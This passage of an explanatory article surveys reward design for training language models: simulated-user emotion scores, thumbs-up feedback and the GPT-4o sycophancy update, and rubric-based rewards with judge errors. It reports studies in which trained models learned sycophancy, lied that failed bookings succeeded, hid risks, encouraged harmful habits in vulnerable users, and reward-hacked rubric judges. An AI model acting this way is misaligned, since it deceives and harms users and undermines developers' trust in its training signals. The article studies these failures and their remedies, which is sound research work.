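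Other abilities changed little. Scores fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on MATH500 and from 70.4 to 68.6 on a test of following verifiable instructions, but rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Longer replies do not seem to explain the gain on the benchmark, because the best version's replies grew longer only after its emotion scores had risen.

### Is the emotion score verifiable?

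Wang and colleagues call the emotion score deterministic and verifiable, and present it as a way to avoid the reward hacking that affects reward models. But like any simulated user's score, it comes from a language model's judgement, so its validity depends on how well DeepSeek-V3 predicts people's feelings. *Echo-N1* (2025), which also trains a model for empathetic conversation, treats the task as non-verifiable and uses reward models. The term "non-verifiable" fits RLVER too, because its simulated user is in effect a reward model that also writes the user's side of the conversation.

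By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned DeepSeek-V3's preferences would score well on the benchmark whether or not people liked its replies. Wang and colleagues give several reasons to trust the score.

DeepSeek-V3 has to explain each change in the score by referring to the persona, the conversation and the hidden intention. Researchers can then see why a score rose, which they can't do with a reward model that outputs only a number. Requiring explanations probably also makes the scores more consistent. But an explanation can be coherent and still misjudge how people react, and no program checks it during training.

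**Varied personas.** The simulated users want different things, so no single kind of reply should please them all:

| Hidden intention | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 |
| Deep empathy and not just comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
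| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

Constant flattery should fail with a user who wants criticism, but 123 of the 500 simulated users want agreement or praise whatever they have done. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis stayed rare, even though 184 of the users want one or the other. Wang and colleagues regard the rarity of advice as a sign that the policy avoided an easy shortcut. Their appendix suggests another explanation, that the default simulated user may react well to general encouragement even when it does not address the user's goal. The variety of users is also limited because DeepSeek-V3 simulates all 500, so any bias it has could show up in every one of them.

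**Agreement with psychological scales.** The emotion score has a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess counselling and other relationships. However, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, rate the simulated user's thoughts, which DeepSeek-V3 had also written. The correlation therefore shows that the model's scores fit its own explanations. The emotion score's correlation of 0.79 with measures of empathy in the conversation also relies on ratings from DeepSeek-V3.

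In one of two more informative checks, Zhang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with four different models as the simulated user. The resulting rankings of ten chatbots correlated with one another at 0.84 or higher, so DeepSeek-V3's judgments of chatbots are not very unusual among language models. But none of these chatbots had trained against the simulated user, and training could exploit a quirk in it that ordinary replies rarely trigger.

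Zhang and colleagues also showed four people 100 points in conversations and asked whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. On average, the people agreed with the simulated user 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 can evidently distinguish a kind reply from a hurtful one about as well as an outside reader. However, the test covered only the direction of the change, and the four people judged someone else's feelings from a description that stated the hidden intention.

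### Simulated users compared with people

The readers in that check never took part in a conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with people who talked to the same customer-service agent. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49.0% when GPT-4o simulated the user. Simulated users also gave more information at once and complained less about mistakes. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

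Simulated users also rated the agent higher than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher by 18% of the scale. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and slightly underrated whether the agent had completed the task. GRPO would remove a constant bonus by subtracting the group's average, but a policy could exploit uneven errors like these by improving its manner and neglecting the task.

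*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones on coding and writing tasks.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such gaps matter for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT models. The reward came from two judges applying a rubric, so the experiment tests the simulated user as a conversation partner, not as the source of the reward. In the evaluation, 283 people then worked on writing tasks with pairs of the resulting assistants and chose the better response at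 each turn.

| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with that simulated user | How often people preferred the trained assistant to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on human messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

The two assistants improved almost equally in simulation, but people noticed an improvement only in the one trained with the fine-tuned user. The one trained with a role-playing user gained 20 points in simulation, with no measurable improvement for real users. RLVER's simulated users are also role-playing models, but with much more detailed instructions. In the study by Suh and colleagues, adding personas and real opening messages improved the trained assistant, but it still did worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned user on an automatic test built from real conversations.

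Simulating the user with a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. The choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and code, where success depends less on how the conversation goes.

Fine-tuning a simulated user on human messages does not always make it more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tested one such model, UserLM-8B, and it resembled people less than most general models did. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They think such models are too weak at following the detailed instructions in these tasks, whereas Suh and colleagues gave theirs only a general aim.

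Newer work trains the simulated user more carefully. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses people's reports of what they were thinking but did not write. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes two earlier methods that compare the simulated user with a real person's next message. One rewards it for writing a message with similar content, and the other for assigning a high probability to the real message. Both have the same problem as reference answers, because the person could have replied in many other ways.

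Training with a more demanding simulated user can produce a worse model. Wang and colleagues built a version that revealed less about its needs and reacted well to 33% of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the default version. Training with this version lowered the best configuration's score on the ordinary benchmark from 79.2 to 66.4. Even when tested with the demanding user, the model trained with it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the model trained with the default user. Too few attempts probably succeeded to give training much to reinforce.

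*EIBench* (2026) tries to make approval harder to win without making the simulated user silent. The user has separate scores for anger and trust, and is instructed not to change either by much in response to one nice line. A generic acknowledgement moves a score by one or two points, while a reply that changes the person's stance can move it by six to eight. Marek would need more than a quick reassurance, but he could still reward the policy for telling him at length that he did nothing wrong.

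### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Using real users' reactions avoids the problem of unrealistic simulation, but those reactions can still be a poor source of reward. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human preference data tends to favour responses that match the user's views over accurate ones. Training on such data can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear.

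The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

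A small example shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose that an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest reply's lead is

$$0.3\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.3 - 0.7\,w$$

The flattering reply gets the higher reward once $w$ exceeds three sevenths, or about 43%. Below that point, giving user feedback more weight narrows the gap but doesn't change which reply scores higher, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which reply training favours if it crosses the threshold.

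OpenAI's account is not a controlled experiment, so it does not show how much the thumbs data mattered. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, among other things, and OpenAI's early assessment is only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs data for comparison.

The account is more conclusive about testing. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to expose the problem, because people tend to like a sycophantic model at first. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release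 even when user tests look good.

### Training on approval from vulnerable users

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, an experiment can isolate the effect of approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individually rated outputs and does not need pairs to compare.

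The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get approval:

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, and the user cannot see the error | To say that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
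| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first situation reward this encouragement. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. If the model had been unable to tell users apart, training would have discouraged this behavior, because encouraging the habit would have pleased 2% of users and displeased 98%. But each conversation began with a description of the user, and the vulnerable users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model could therefore learn a separate response for them without losing approval from the others. A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from but does not change which response earns the most reward.

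In RLVER, the policy similarly has to work out from the conversation what each simulated user secretly wants, and it gets more reward for supplying it. For most of the eight intentions, this is simply good listening. For users like Marek, it means recognizing that they want to be absolved and absolving them. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used measures sycophancy, so their results do not show whether the trained model also absolves users who really are at fault.

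Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of the users were vulnerable.

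The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They therefore show how such feedback affects models during training, not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the situations are unrealistic, especially the one in which users have a good experience after taking a harmful risk. But the result with 2% of users shows that such feedback can cause harm even when it is uncommon. Similar behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

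### Why a pleasing reply can do harm later

Approval comes at the end of a conversation or during it, while the consequences of a reply may come much later. Here are two replies to Marek, again with invented scores for how he feels:

| Reply | Tonight | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could mix up a date, and his sister should understand | 80 | 40 |
| His sister is probably hurt, and a letter from him might help | 60 | 75 |

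The reassuring reply gets more reward because training uses only the column for tonight. If Marek takes the reply to heart, he may never write to his sister. A thumbs-up button has the same limitation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first statement about the GPT-4o update. In it, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

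Sometimes the user also lacks the information to judge a reply. The person whose booking failed is satisfied until they get to the airport and discover that the model lied. Some harms build up over many conversations that each seem pleasant. *TD-DPO* (2026), on conversations about autism support, cites research suggesting that excessive validation can temporarily raise satisfaction but make people dependent on the model. A dependent user might keep giving good ratings, so even a long record of them would not reveal the problem.

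*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply mirrors the user's emotions too closely:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(x), E(y)) - \tau\big)$$

Here $E(x)$ and $E(y)$ are vectors that represent the sentiment of the user's message and of the reply, sim measures how similar they are, $\tau$ is the similarity at which the penalty starts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty could discourage a model from meeting anger with more anger. But it measures tone, and the problem in Marek's case is content. A cheerful reply telling him he did nothing wrong differs in tone from his unhappy message and would probably escape the penalty, while a sad and honest reply might not.

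A more direct remedy would be to ask people again after a month, but developers would get far fewer answers and would struggle to tell which reply had made the difference. Training for later approval also gives the policy more time to influence the person who gives it. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps of conversation and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, but the training was unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

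## Rewarding answers against a rubric

The rewards for dialogue depend on how a person, or a model playing one, reacts to a reply. A rubric instead lists in advance what a good answer should do, and a judge marks each answer against that list. Rubric rewards are easier to inspect because anyone can see which criteria an answer met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions.

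### From a question to a reward

Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, 7.5 on average.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.
3. During training, a judge (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total weight.

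As a formula, the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. An answer earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding the mistake.

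One question in the medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full amount | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first | Important | 0.7 |
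| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the blood values indicate a severe case | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommended the wrong dose but met every other criterion would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that fails an essential criterion is invalid, but here failing one lowers the reward by only about a fifth.

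Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. Another variant used the same four general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, for every question. It did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In the main experiments, the best variant beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative improvements. A smaller experiment separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

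| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about eight points, and together they added twelve. Rubrics helped weak judges the most. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter judge, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7.

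One weakness of the main HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to explain this way, because those questions have known answers.

### RLVR as a rubric with one criterion

Gunjal and colleagues argue that RLVR is a special case of their method. If a rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1, and a program checks it by comparing the answer with a known correct answer, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

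GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) correctly gives the probability of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one answer passes and $G$ is the number of answers. With eight answers and a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups provide no signal. Longer rubrics make ties much rarer because they give partial credit for several criteria.

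But the formula leaves out what makes RLVR dependable in mathematics, where a program checks a single criterion that covers nearly everything the designers want. With a rubric, a language model usually does the marking, and even if it marks all seven criteria correctly, they may miss much of what makes an answer good. A maths answer with the wrong final number also scores 0 because no other criterion can offset the error. The answer with the wrong dose of bicarbonate still scores 0.81 because it earns points on other criteria.

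### Six criteria and two answers

Suppose somebody asks how to treat a small burn at home, and the rubric has six equally weighted criteria, five for content and one against false claims. A short answer meets three of the content criteria and makes no false claims. A long answer meets all five but also recommends putting butter on the burn.

| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
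| Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Take off any jewellery near it | No | Yes |
| Cover it with cling film | Yes | Yes |
| Take a painkiller if it hurts | No | Yes |
| See a doctor if it is larger than your hand | Yes | Yes |
| Makes no false claims | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **4/6** | **5/6** |

Training will still favour the long answer, the one with the butter, even though the judge has marked everything correctly. If the last criterion has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, the short answer scores $(3+w)/(5+w)$ and the long one scores $5/(5+w)$, so the short answer wins only if $w$ is more than 2. Even then, the long answer could add more false claims without lowering its score, because it has already failed the only criterion that penalises them.

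### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks criteria wrongly or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and scientific questions using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. During training, either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers. A panel of three frontier models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

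Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
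| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's gains in each interval were undeserved. The two judges differed by only nine percentage points on ordinary medical answers, but the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

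Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. With the weak judge providing the reward, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the HealthBench score, but the best model from that run came well before the end of training.

The judges that passed empty replies made a cruder mistake than these. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error, which the burn rubric can illustrate:

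- **Part of a criterion counts as the whole (36.0%).** The answer recommends running water but leaves out the 20 minutes.
- **The judge fills in something unstated (34.6%).** The answer describes a large burn as serious, and the judge assumes that this means seeing a doctor.
- **A loose match counts as an exact one (29.4%).** The answer recommends a sticking plaster, and the judge accepts it as cling film.

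The proportions of each kind of error hardly changed between the two judges, between medicine and science, or as training progressed. A stronger judge made fewer errors, but of the same kinds. These errors came from ordinary judges with ordinary instructions, whereas other researchers have planted biases in judges to study how a policy finds them.

### The self-internalisation gap

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They call it the self-internalisation gap. To measure it, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then compare the probability that the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

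$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}$$

Here $C$ is the rubric, $y$ is an answer sampled with the rubric in the prompt, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The gap is usually negative, because the policy assigns a lower probability to an answer written to fit the rubric when the rubric is not in the prompt. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

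Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it was no use for deciding when to stop training under the weak judge. Developers could therefore end training once the gap stops moving toward zero, without needing a panel.

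In a related test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical questions when its prompt included the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The model could write answers that met the criteria before training, so training may mostly have taught it to guess what a rubric was likely to contain.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

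The strong judge made far fewer errors, but training with it did not produce answers that other judges preferred when they had no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

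| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The burn example shows this pattern. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that require an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid something carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should include, but they can't list every way it could be misleading or tedious.

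Over training, the share of the rubric's criteria for things to include that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria for things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the answers became almost three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations do not prove that the imbalance in weight caused the decline in avoidance.

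The self-internalisation gap did not reveal this problem. Under the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the end of training. The gap measures how closely the policy approaches answers written for the rubric, so it misses anything the rubric leaves out.

The 78.4% also depends on the judges' instructions, which listed conciseness as one of five qualities and ranked a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. That preference is reasonable for medical advice, but it disadvantages the trained model, whose answers grew longer. On HealthBench questions, where its answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

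*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested rubric training in four domains, with two judges that saw no rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges found that training made medical answers worse and writing better. In science, the result depended on the judge. The harm therefore depends on the domain, and it may be especially bad in medicine because extra material can hide the one piece of advice that matters.

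### Better criteria

Some methods revise the rubric as the policy changes. Fixed criteria become less informative once every answer in a group meets them, and their writers cannot anticipate new ways to exploit them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference model during training and turns the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests that included AlpacaEval and GPQA. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria and changes their weights in response to the policy's errors.

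Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared several remedies using the same starting model and medical data as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 marked the answers and, without a rubric, compared each trained model with the original:

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Preferred to the original | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
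| Rubric revised during training | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |

Revising the rubric gave the highest coverage and more than tripled how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the original model about nine times out of ten.

The last two rows test penalties for known tricks. The added criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, the qualities that had suffered. They barely helped, probably because two more items on a long list carry little weight and a yes-or-no score cannot distinguish slight padding from heavy padding. A penalty for a specific trick may work better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a system called DR Tulu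 that adds negative rules as it detects new forms of reward hacking. Such rules can only address tricks that a person or model has noticed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on a simple template. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Neither method by itself makes a judge penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

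#### Rubrics from experts

The evidence is mixed on whether having experts write the criteria improves results. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones made judges 27% more accurate on average. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on format and length and to miss unstated requirements. In another test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with carelessly written ones.

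But Gunjal and colleagues got a slightly lower score with physicians' rubrics (34.8) than with model-written ones (35.9). The two findings are compatible, because their model wrote its rubrics from reference answers that already contained expert knowledge. When it wrote them without those answers, the score fell to 32.0. Experts may therefore contribute as much by approving one good answer as by writing a rubric.

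Expert time is also expensive. HealthBench needed 262 physicians, and another benchmark took more than ten hours of expert work per task. Bansal and colleagues spread a small amount of expert judgement further. They were training a model to rewrite search queries for a financial company's assistant, although they ran the experiments on a public collection of questions:

1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades.
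2. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria.
3. They checked that a judge using the rubric agreed with expert grades that they had held back.
4. They combined the rubric score with a score that a program computed from the search results.

The combined reward varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and it improved search results by up to 6.7%. The third step is the most widely useful because it can expose a bad rubric before training. But a program could already check whether a search had found the answer, which it can't do for most open-ended tasks.

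Some kinds of quality may not break down into criteria. A lawyer, for example, can apparently recognise the better of two documents without being able to list what makes it better. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal work in which experts' direct comparisons of documents had a correlation of 0.908 with the true ranking, while rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150.

### Changing how the marks add up

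Other researchers have kept the criteria and changed the calculation. Ryu and colleagues point out that an ordinary rubric score measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Their reward, called FORK, adds a measure of precision:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the sentences that help to meet it share equally. If five sentences make the same point, each gets 0.2.
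3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader chooses.
4. The grader separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.
5. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward combines precision with recall $R$:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the importance of recall relative to precision and is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

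For the burn, the short answer has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 1, for a score of 0.75. If the long answer has twelve sentences and five of them are necessary and correct, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.42, for a score of 0.59. The short answer now scores higher, and every further false or useless sentence lowers the long answer's score.

In medicine, GPT-5.4 preferred the FORK model to the original 68.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the model trained with the ordinary rubric. Coverage fell only from 35.7 to 32.5, and answers were less than half as long. In science, the preference rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%.

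A much simpler reward did almost as well. Ryu and colleagues had a grader compare each new answer with one from the original model and give a reward of 1 if the new answer was better overall on coverage, necessity and correctness. The model trained with this reward won 65.4% of the medical comparisons, although its coverage was lower, at 27.5. Most of the improvement in preference therefore seems to come from rewarding the right qualities, while scoring each sentence seems mainly to help preserve coverage. In the test, GPT-5.4 was also instructed to value conciseness and correctness, which gave both rewards an advantage. No people took part in the comparison.

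#### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the weighted sum itself can reward worse answers, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

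The trained model's answers reflected those incentives. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Suppose the burn rubric groups running water, cling film and the ban on false claims. The long answer loses all three points because of the butter and scores 3/6. The short answer keeps those points, gets another for saying when to see a doctor, and scores 4/6.

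The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several rewards. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria on which physicians had agreed:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
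| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the same list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the decline. Grouping the criteria without rewording them helped, and so did having the judge give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues also found that an overall score worked better than a sum, and using one is simpler than ProRubric.

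None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Points still add up across groups, so a policy can raise its score by adding material, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection did better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3 with coverage close to ProRubric's, but it lowered scores on science and medical exams.

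#### Programs for the criteria they can check

A program can also check any rubric criterion that has an exact answer, leaving only the rest to a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. A language model extracts a value, such as a time or a number, from the policy's answer without access to the correct value, and a program compares the two. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets zero reward, so optional details cannot make up for the failure.

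Accuracy on ordinary answers was almost the same with the program (95.0%) as without it (95.3%). The program helped more on answers designed to cause mistakes, reducing the share of undeserved credit from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that never gave a final choice and from 21.2% to 18.0% for deliberate attacks. Across three training collections, the full method's average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than that of ordinary RLVR.

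Most of those benchmarks have known answers, and a program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to test the grader. A rubric for a condolence letter might have only one criterion that a program could check, such as whether the name of the person who died is spelled correctly.

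## How a rising reward comes apart from quality

Rubric scores, caption quizzes, a simulated user's emotion score and counts of shared words are all proxy rewards. Each stands in for the quality that the designers want and can differ from it. Three related terms are easy to mix up:

- *Over-optimisation* is a stage of training, the part after quality has stopped rising, whatever the cause.
- *Reward hacking* is a way of earning reward, by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, and it can happen from the first step.
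- *Goodhart's law* is a general adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to people too. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average true reward, meaning the intended quality. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

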